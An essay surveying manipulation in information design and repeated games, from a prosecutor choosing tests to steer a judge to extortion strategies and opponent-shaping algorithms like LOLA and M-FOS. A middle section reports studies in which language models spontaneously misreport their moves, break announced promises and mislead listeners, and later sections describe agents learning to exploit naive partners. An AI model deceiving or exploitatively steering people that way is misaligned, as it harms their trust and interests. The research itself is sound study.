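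A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and whom to question. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

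Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, guilt is less likely than innocence in every case, so the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30 guilty defendants. But the prosecutor can do better with a test that all 30 guilty defendants fail, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones:

- if a defendant passes, the judge knows that he is innocent and acquits;
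- if a defendant fails, the chance that he is guilty is 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is just enough for her to convict.

The judge therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. This is the most convictions the prosecutor can get. She convicts only in groups where at least half are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants, she will convict at most 30 innocent ones. Her willingness to convict at even odds barely changes the result. If she required slightly more than 50%, the prosecutor could use a test that all 30 guilty defendants and only 29 innocent ones fail, and get 59 convictions.

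| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Robertson shows that a prosecutor still benefits when the judge is far more averse to convicting the innocent than to acquitting the guilty, provided he doesn't underestimate how averse she is. For example, if she required 90% certainty, he could use a test that the 30 guilty defendants and 3 innocent ones fail, which would get him 33 convictions. If he wrongly thought that 50% would satisfy her, he would get none.

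### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

On the hidden-influence account, the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge, because she knows what he wants and how he chose the test. The trickery account also suggests that he doesn't, because she believes, as she should, that a defendant who fails is 50% likely to be guilty. The test even improves her estimates. The average squared gap between her estimate and the truth, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0, falls from 0.21 to 0.15. But her verdicts are no more accurate than before, because the prosecutor gives her only the information that leads to more convictions.

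A small change to the story makes it a clear case of manipulation under both accounts. Suppose the test's errors are random, so an innocent defendant who passes once may fail the next time. Whenever someone passes, the prosecutor secretly repeats the test once and reports only the second result. About 47 of the 70 innocent defendants then fail. The judge still believes those who fail are 50% likely to be guilty, but the true figure is 39%. She convicts 77 people and gets only 53 verdicts right, fewer than if she had ignored the prosecutor.

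The accounts based on reasons are harder to apply to the original story. A failed test is a reason to think someone guilty, and the judge gives it the right weight. But Gorin asks whether the process of influence deliberately fails to track reasons, and the prosecutor chose a test that 30 innocent people would fail when he could have had a perfect one. He also looks like a manipulator on Klenk's view, because he cares about revealing reasons to the judge only so far as this gets convictions. Renzo's account requires that the prosecutor interfere with the judge's efforts to respond to her reasons. Whether he does depends on what his investigation is compared with, since she does worse than she would have with a perfect investigation, but no worse than with none.

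The best argument for the prosecutor is that listening to him can't make the judge worse off. She gets 70 verdicts right whether she uses the report or ignores it. Anyone who gathers evidence has to decide what to look for, and we don't usually call a company manipulative for funding the study most likely to favour its product, as long as it publishes the design and all the results. When Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a sender who intends "manipulating her action for his own benefit", they seem to mean only that he wants to change what she does.

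But the prosecutor's report could be honest and still be manipulative, because manipulation need not be deceptive, as Cohen argues in *Manipulation and Deception* (2020). The judge also had no say in which test the prosecutor ordered. This makes the case resemble Smith's dealings with the clinic, where he arranged matters so that the right response was the one he wanted. If prosecutors have the power to investigate so that courts can find out the truth, this one is misusing it, and Noggle's suggestion about power grabs would apply here. It would not apply to the company, which has no similar duty to find out the truth for its customers.

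I think the second argument is stronger for a public prosecutor, but it depends on the duties of his office, so it may not apply to a company and its customers even though the mathematics would be the same. The prosecutor steers the judge, but the people who suffer most are innocent defendants. The judge would convict none of them without his investigation, and she convicts 30 with it.

Real judges also make mistakes with probabilities, which gives the prosecutor another way to influence them. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes signalling, which reveals information about the facts, from framing, which may change a listener's beliefs in ways that Bayes's rule does not justify. The prosecutor could say that no guilty person has ever passed his test, or that half the people who fail it are innocent. Both are true, and a perfect reasoner who knew the test's design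 would respond to them in the same way. If he chose the first because he expected the judge to overestimate the chance of guilt, he would be trying to give her a faulty belief, so the trickery account would count his choice as manipulation.

### Misleading messages from language models

Language models can send signals in these games without being told to be honest or to lie. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested eight models and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. In the standard version, a model chose between two moves, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named the move the model had not chosen. They ran each condition 144 times per model.

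The main game was Matching Pennies. There were three comparison games: one in which every payoff was zero, a Stag Hunt, and a version of Matching Pennies in which the other player had already moved, so the message could not affect the result. A further version added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt. The table gives the share of trials with a deceptive message.

| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | All payoffs zero | Message too late to matter | Told lying is wrong |
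|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

Some of these mismatches are probably errors, since Llama 3 70B misreported its move in 22% of trials even when there was nothing to gain. But five of the eight models misreported their moves significantly more often when a false message could help them than when the game had no payoffs or the message came too late. The reminder about lying significantly reduced deception in four models. It eliminated deception in GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference to Llama 3 70B.

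The Stag Hunt results fit Aumann's argument closely. In 164 trials, a model chose the safe move and then announced the stag-like one, while the reverse happened in only 8. The models had to choose before they wrote, the order in which Farrell thought such announcements least credible. The evidence that better reasoners deceive more selectively is weaker. Taylor and Bergen correlated the models' scores on a mathematics test with three measures of how much incentives affected their deception, and only one correlation was significant. All these models are also old by now.

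Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense.

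These rates don't measure how often models set out to mislead. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, and their prompts told the models to maximise their own payout. Some of the broken promises also look harmless. In one game, every player loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If someone does, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1. When two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and earn $1 without hurting anybody, as long as the other keeps the promise. If both back out for the same reason, they each lose $5.

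In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents declared their intentions in a sustainability game where they could attack one another. When the rules did not permit lying, 44% of declarations didn't match what the agent did on its next turn. When the rules permitted it, 65% didn't match. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. This measure also counts an agent as lying if it sincerely declared a plan and then changed it, so the 44% figure may overstate the deception.

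Researchers have often studied deception by instructing models to deceive, but their results may not apply when models deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained detectors on the internal activity of one Llama model. Detectors trained on spontaneous deception recognised instructed deception almost perfectly, but those trained on instructed deception were less accurate on the spontaneous kind.

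Cheap talk can help language models too. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every round. Messages reduced the rate at which models switched moves between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised average payoffs in all four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where promises to cooperate are not credible. Without messages, two of the four models switched in more than 90% of rounds, so much of the improvement came from correcting very erratic play. Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether the messages were honest.

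Comparing a model's messages with its moves would not reveal that it was behaving like the prosecutor, because everything it told its partner could be true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead used a measure based on how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. With no instruction to deceive, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 in a conversation about housing, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.52. The difference may partly reflect ability, since the version without that training might not have been able to fully handle the strategic side of the task. Deception was most frequent in conversations about giving to charity, where a model may treat being persuasive as part of being helpful.

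## Teaching, commitment and threats

The prosecutor steered the judge by choosing what she would learn. A steerer can also repeat a move until his partner expects it, or show through his actions how he will respond to each of hers. The partner may then understand his strategy perfectly and choose her best reply. If she still has a complaint against him, it can't be that he gave her a false belief.

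### Teaching by example

Economists call the patient stag hunter's method strategic teaching. A player accepts low payoffs at first so that the partner learns to expect a certain move. In *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) modelled a mix of adaptive players, who respond only to their own past experience, and sophisticated players, who anticipate how others learn and can teach them. They found that this model described and predicted behaviour better than one in which everyone is adaptive. *Strategic Learning and Teaching* (Camerer and Ho, 2000) had earlier recommended teaching to managers for both "reassuring partners and intimidating competitors".

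In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) looked for students in New York who tried to teach their partners. In the main experiment, 64 students played two games for 20 rounds each, with the same partner throughout each game. Each player had three moves, and each game had only one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The students also predicted their partner's move in every round and earned money for accuracy, so the researchers could tell when someone gave up points in the current round. When players did this in the first ten rounds, they chose their equilibrium move 62% of the time in one game and 46% in the other, compared with about a third if they had been making random mistakes.

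One teacher played his equilibrium move for five rounds while his partner kept playing something else. He gave up in the sixth, the same round his partner first switched. Seeing this, he tried again, and from the ninth round on they both played the equilibrium. In another pair, the teacher persisted for ten rounds and then stopped because the partner's predictions had hardly changed. That partner would have earned 37% more by sticking with the equilibrium move after first trying it in round four.

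About half the pairs settled on the equilibrium, 17 of 32 in one game and 16 of 32 in the other. Hyndman and colleagues attribute most of the failures to slow learning. They estimated how much weight each player gave to old rounds, on a scale from 0 (only the last round counts) to 1 (every round counts equally). Players in unsuccessful pairs averaged 0.85 in both games, while those who followed a teacher to the equilibrium averaged 0.56 and 0.62.

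These games left little doubt about what to teach. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, used one in which each player had a different favourite. The first number is player 1's payoff:

- if both play X, they get 40 and 52;
- if player 1 plays Y and player 2 plays Z, they get 44 and 46;
- if player 1 plays Z and player 2 plays Y, they get 30 and 60;
- if both play Y, they get 10 and 20.

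The first three outcomes are equilibria. Each player's favourite is the one in which they play Y and the other gives in by playing Z, while X is a compromise. Of 76 subjects, 40 kept the same partner for 30 rounds and the rest changed partners every round. Player 2 has more to gain from leading. Subjects in that role departed from their best response in 43% of rounds with a fixed partner, compared with 28% with changing partners. Player 1's behaviour did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

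Terracol and Vaksmann excluded three of the fixed pairs, mainly because of inconsistent predictions. Of the other 17, six ended up mostly playing player 1's favourite outcome, six player 2's and two the compromise, while three never settled. Persistence seems to have mattered, since player 2 went against their own predictions to play Y in 26% of rounds in the pairs that settled on player 2's favourite, compared with 12% in those that settled on player 1's. With six pairs in each group, the difference is only borderline significant, but it fits the paper's conclusion that tenacious teachers can reach their favourite outcome at their opponents' expense.

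If her partner will keep playing Y, player 1's best reply is to give in and play Z, which gives her 30 points, compared with 22 from X and 10 from Y. She understands him correctly and still gets 10 points less than the compromise would have given her.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, wrote two strategies for leading a partner that learns. Both apply to any repeated game between two players. Bully chooses a move in three steps:

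1. For each of its own moves, it works out which reply would pay the partner best.
2. It compares what it would earn itself in each of those outcomes.
3. It picks the move with the highest result and plays it in every round, whatever the partner does.

In the Chicken game given earlier, Bully's expected payoff is 1 if it swerves, because the partner will go straight, and 3 if it goes straight, because the partner will swerve. So it always goes straight. In the Stag Hunt, the same calculation gives 4 for the stag and 1 for the hare, so Bully always hunts stag, just as the patient hunter does.

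Godfather makes the partner an offer and backs it with a threat. It first works out each player's security level, which is the most that player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels.
2. It plays its own half of that pair in the first round.
3. After any round in which the partner played the other half, Godfather plays its half again.
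4. After any other round, it plays the move that holds the partner to its security level.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In Chicken, it swerves as long as its partner does and goes straight after any round in which the partner went straight. The partner can then get a payoff of at most 1, but if it goes straight again, Godfather crashes too. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* addresses this problem by looking for the punishment that deters the partner while leaving the punisher as well off as possible.

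Littman and Stone paired each strategy with simple learning programs for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. In a Stag Hunt where the best outcome had a payoff of 3, two learners without memory averaged 1.43 when paired with each other. Bully averaged 2.85 against one of these learners, which did about as well. In a version of Chicken, Bully averaged 3.37 and kept its partner to about 1.5.

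In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather averaged 2.95 with a learner that could remember its own previous move, close to the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. It averaged 1.38 with a learner that couldn't, because that learner couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done. Littman and Stone add that a player may sometimes gain by convincing others that it understands too little to be worth threatening.

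### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A player using tit-for-tat offers the partner equal terms, but William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can insist on much better ones. Each of their zero-determinant strategies consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A player who chooses these probabilities correctly can enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. This relationship may be fair. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives the example of a player who ensures that both get the same payoff.

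*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) sets out the conditions for the extortionate kind. Call the extorter's average payoff s₁, the partner's s₂ and the payoff for mutual defection P. The extorter enforces

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. In Press and Dyson's example χ is 3. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects on the other. The extorter's average gain above 1 must therefore be three times the partner's.

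For four probabilities to achieve this, the extorter's gain above 1 in each round, minus three times the partner's gain above 1, must average zero.

| Last round | Difference | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22 in 26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13 in 26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 in 26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

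Each chance starts at 26 in 26 if the extorter has just cooperated and at 0 if it has just defected, then changes by the difference in the middle column. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the extorter can only stop cooperating as often as it starts. The partner's choices affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this average.

The partner's choices do affect how much there is to divide:

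| Partner cooperates | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and takes 5 points in each of the others. No mixture of the game's outcomes gives the partner more than 1.91 points per round while keeping the ratio at three to one. Full cooperation is therefore the partner's best reply, and *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that it gives the extorter a higher score than mutual cooperation would.

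A partner who improves her own payoff step by step, without asking why the strategy responds as it does, will tend to end up cooperating fully. A partner who understands the strategy can refuse. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares her position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. She can refuse by playing tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' average payoffs equal. Equal averages fit a three-to-one ratio only if neither player gains anything, so both end up with 1. In *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Young (2017) found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn.

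### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse to cooperate fully with an extorter. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every participant they played, but they earned less than the generous players. Participants withheld some cooperation, which lowered their own scores but lowered the extorters' scores more. If the extortion factor is 3, the extorter loses three points for every point the partner gives up.

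*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reported the opposite result and suggested that Hilbe and colleagues' subjects might have had too little chance to learn. But later experiments indicate that the extorter's position also matters. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who played extortionately did better than their partners but worse than generous players, until the researchers added a €10 bonus. The partners kept punishing the extorters at their own expense, but the extorters still didn't become more cooperative.

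Extortion paid without any bonus in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where one member of a group could have another replaced. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 cooperated less than their partners and were counted as extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and their partners averaged 16.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to extort, but they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

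These results suggest that understanding an extorter protects people only if they can withstand the losses from refusing. They also show that people sometimes refuse a strategy's terms even when accepting them is the best reply.

### Shared conventions and corners

The next table compares several kinds of open steering. The Stag Hunt and Chicken rows use the payoffs from the earlier table of games, and the Prisoner's Dilemma rows use Press and Dyson's.

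| Steering | Partner gets | Partner can guarantee | If both players do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunting stag | 4 | 1 | 4 each |
| Godfather in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 3 each |
| Godfather in Chicken | 2 | 1 | 2 each |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 1.91 | 1 | 1 each |
| Bully in Chicken | 1 | 1 | −5 each |
| Player 2 insisting on Y in Terracol and Vaksmann's game | 30 | 30 | 10 and 20 |

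Asking whether the partner gains doesn't reliably distinguish teaching a convention from cornering a partner, because the answer depends on the comparison, as it did for the judge. The extorter's partner gains 0.91 compared with mutual defection but loses 1.09 compared with mutual cooperation. An extorter will prefer the first comparison, and the payoffs alone don't show that this choice is wrong.

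Another possible test is whether the partner keeps her fallback payoff. If that means her security level, the most she can guarantee herself, then every row passes, because nobody can push a careful player below it. The test excludes only steerers who change the game itself. A player who can have his partner replaced comes closer to doing that, since she may lose the chance to play at all if she refuses him.

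Whether the steerer makes a threat seems a more promising test of manipulation, but what he demands matters at least as much. The stag hunter makes no threat, and a partner who ignores him can go on catching hares. Bully's partner in Chicken faces a crash that Bully has created by refusing to turn. But Godfather threatens the same crash to get both drivers to swerve, and the extorter threatens nothing worse than mutual defection, which tit-for-tat also threatens.

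The last column is more useful. Littman and Stone observe that two Godfathers would cooperate in Chicken while two Bullies would crash. Two extorters would defect for ever, because each demands three times the other's gain. A convention can still work when both players insist on it, whereas Bully in Chicken and the extorter need a partner who plays differently. The test has limits, though. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, neither can cross if both drivers insist on going first or both insist on waiting. One has to go first, and whether the arrangement is fair depends on something else, such as whether they take turns.

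The pressure account classifies the cases differently. Tit-for-tat, extortion and the threat to defect for ever all count as manipulation, and Bully's crash may amount to coercion. The stag hunter applies no pressure, so that case doesn't count. Anyone who thinks tit-for-tat is a fair way to sustain cooperation will want to add a further condition, and a natural one would concern the terms the partner is offered.

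All these strategies fit the idea of situational manipulation to some degree. The extorter traps the partner by preventing her from getting a long-run average payoff of 3, while tit-for-tat removes only her chance to profit from defecting.

Noggle's suggestion about misused rules fits the radio spectrum auctions that led Littman and Stone to study threats, though it hardly applied to the bare game of Chicken. The law treats talk between bidders as collusion, so bidders threaten one another through their bids. In the paper's example, two bidders each value two licences at $4 apiece, and the price of a licence can rise from $1 to $3. If both compete for both licences, each bidder expects to gain $1 and the seller gets $6. If each fears retaliation and leaves one licence to the other, each gains $3 and the seller gets $2. The bidders have used their bids to teach each other a convention that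 works when both insist on it, and to get around a rule that protects the seller.

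## How one learner shapes another's updates

A shaper chooses its behaviour to influence how its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a teammate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics", but this technical use of "manipulate" doesn't settle whether the partner is wronged.

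### The naive learner's next step

A program's strategy depends on numbers called parameters. In the Stag Hunt, the simplest strategy has only one, the probability of hunting stag. Call it p for hunter 1 and q for hunter 2. With the payoffs used so far, hunter 2's average payoff is

V₂ = 1 + 2p − q + 2pq.

A naive learner calculates the slope of its payoff, which is the rate at which the payoff would change if it adjusted its own parameter slightly while the other player stayed the same. For hunter 2 this slope is 2p − 1, so it moves towards stag if p is above the 50% threshold from earlier and towards hare if p is below it. The size of the move is the slope multiplied by a step size, which sets how fast the hunter learns.

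If two naive learners both start with a 40% chance of hunting stag and a step size of 0.2, each has a slope of −0.2 and drops to 36%. The slope then gets steeper, and after five updates both always hunt hare. But hunter 2's direction depends only on p, which hunter 1 controls.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this fact into a learning rule known as LOLA. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected payoff given both players' parameters. A LOLA agent tries to increase

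V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇V₂.

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, which are p and q in the Stag Hunt.
- ∇V₂ is the slope of the partner's payoff with respect to the partner's own parameters, which is the direction a naive learner moves in.
- η is the partner's step size, so Δθ₂ is the partner's anticipated next step.

The agent therefore judges its parameters by the payoff it will get after its partner has learned from them. Earlier work had predicted the partner's step and found the best reply to it. LOLA also accounts for the effect of the agent's own parameters on that step. For small steps, this adds a shaping term to the naive slope. The term is the product of three factors: how much the agent gains from a change in the partner's parameters, how much the agent's parameters affect the partner's slope, and η.

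In the Stag Hunt, hunter 1's payoff rises with q at a rate of 2 + 2p, and hunter 2's slope rises with p at a rate of 2. When both hunters hunt stag 40% of the time and η is 0.2, the shaping term is 2.8 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.12. This outweighs the naive slope of −0.2, so hunter 1 moves towards stag. The table shows how often each hunter hunts stag when every step size is 0.2.

| Updates | Each of two naive learners | LOLA hunter | Its naive partner |
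|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 36% |
| 2 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| 3 | 23% | 100% | 51% |
| 4 | 12% | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The partner learns by the same rule in both cases. It turns back towards stag at its second update because the LOLA hunter has passed 50% by then.

### Why LOLA can produce tit-for-tat

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't shape its partner if its strategy is just a single probability of cooperating. Whatever the agent does, the partner gets 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating. Changing how often the agent cooperates therefore doesn't affect the partner's slope, and the shaping term is zero. To shape the partner, the agent has to make its cooperation depend on what the partner did.

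Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after the partner has cooperated and with probability b after the partner has defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point but raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b, and the agent's cooperation gives the partner 3 points. In a long game, if the partner cooperates in a share q of rounds, the slope of its average payoff with respect to q is therefore 3(a − b) − 1. A naive partner will learn to cooperate if a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

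A naive agent lowers both a and b, because it loses a point each time it cooperates. A LOLA agent also counts what it gains when its partner cooperates more, which is 3 − (a − b), or at least 2. Raising a increases the partner's slope at a rate of 3, and so does lowering b. With η at 0.2, the shaping term for a is at least 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, while the direct loss from raising a is at most 1. So a rises to 1 and b falls to 0, which matches how tit-for-tat responds to a partner's moves.

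This calculation does not reward cooperation or fairness for its own sake. If η were below about 0.17, the agent would start to withhold cooperation from a partner that always cooperated, because the direct loss from cooperating would outweigh the shaping term.

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of naive learners −1.98. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. In Matching Pennies, LOLA agents usually settled on playing each side half the time, while naive learners did not settle.

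When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 on average and the learner scored −1.54. The learner did better than it would have against another naive learner, but worse than the LOLA agent did. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, so the learner would have gained by switching to LOLA too.

The basic version of LOLA assumes that the agent knows its partner's parameters and that the partner is a naive learner. The second assumption is false if the partner also uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses points when the other takes its colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. LOLA agents also look only one update ahead.

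### Shaping over many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, addressed these problems by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a game. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows in simple games:

1. The shaper and its partner start with random strategies.
2. The shaper observes both strategies and chooses the one it will use in the next repeated game.
3. They play that game, and the partner updates its strategy by whatever method it uses.
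4. They repeat the second and third steps until the partner has made 100 updates.
5. The shaper then adjusts its way of choosing strategies to increase its total payoff over all 100 games, and the process starts again with a new partner.

The shaper doesn't need to know how its partner learns, because it finds out by trial and error how its own strategies change the partner's. It can also accept a loss in an early game if this improves its payoffs in later ones.

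This longer view made the shaper much more exploitative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS scored higher against every other method tested than it would have through mutual cooperation. Naive learners scored below −2, although always defecting would have guaranteed them at least that much. Their updates were too small to reach their best response before the shaper changed its strategy again. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the shaper first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated consistently, then switched between extortion and outright defection.

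Faster learning didn't fully protect the partner. When the partner could see the shaper's next strategy and prepare a nearly optimal reply, the shaper still averaged −0.71 by using the kind of extortion Press and Dyson discovered.

The results also depended on the shaper's training partners and reward. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, whereas two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Lu and colleagues achieved this reciprocity by starting the agents with naive partners and gradually replacing these with other shapers. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that a shaper rewarded for the average payoff of both players led every partner tested to full cooperation.

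### Influencing where the partner settles

Even 100 updates may be too few if a partner is slow to change. Kim and colleagues instead had the agent maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. This average depends on the behaviour the partner eventually settles into, so a temporary loss on the way there doesn't affect it.

They tested the idea in a game where two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The agent preferred Bach. Its partner kept a running estimate of what each choice was worth and started out favouring Stravinsky. The agent learned to keep choosing Bach, earning nothing, until the partner's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. From then on, the agent got 2 points per round. Some of Terracol and Vaksmann's subjects got their favourite outcome by persisting in the same way.

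With Xie and colleagues' method, the agent often settled for Stravinsky because later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent gets 1 point per round if both choose Stravinsky, and each round counts 90% as much as the one before. Holding out for Bach is worthwhile only if the partner gives in within six rounds. If the agent instead maximizes its average reward over unlimited rounds, holding out is worthwhile however long the partner takes to give in. Kim and colleagues' practical algorithm does take some account of rewards along the way, so it doesn't treat a fast and a slow route as equally good.

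### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the player's average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

A₁ + βγ × S₁ × A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the partner's advantages in the present round, and S₁ is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with older ones usually counting less. β reflects how strongly the partner is assumed to favour actions that pay it more, and γ is the weight given to the next round relative to the present one.

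For example, suppose an action lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, raises its partner's by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If S₁ is 2, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to choose the action. If S₁ is −2, the result is −1.5, and the agent becomes less likely to choose it. The agent helps its partner if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far and harms its partner if it has gone badly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

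The agent no longer has to simulate its partner's updates, though the method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own payoff and is more likely to choose actions with higher payoffs. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's shaping term can be written in a similar form under certain technical conditions. In their version of the coin game, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and with a partner that always cooperated, but a partner that always defected couldn't exploit them. They differ from M-FOS in cooperating with the unconditional cooperator, since M-FOS exploited weak partners unless its reward or training discouraged this.

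*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies can spend money on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. With the original settings, even strong incentives to favour climate-friendly companies hardly changed the outcome, so the researchers had to make the economy a social dilemma by making the climate 70 times more responsive to spending. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than agents trained with a standard method, while spending significantly less on mitigation.

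### One algorithm for exploitation and coordination

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the M-FOS approach to language models in October 2025. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. The naive learner's prompt gave the payoffs and both players' moves in the previous round. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The naive learner updated its parameters after each episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after a trial of five episodes, so the shaper learned to maximise its payoff across several of its partner's updates.

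After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives the average points per round. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, and all other payoffs stayed the same.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner | Partner's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
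| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.02 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | +2.66 |
| Modified Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | +1.86 |

The same algorithm produced both exploitation and coordination. The two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma make the best comparison because the partner's payoffs and way of learning were the same in both. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, the partner's loss of 0.90 became a gain of 1.86. They also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for each game, so the reward wasn't the only thing that changed.

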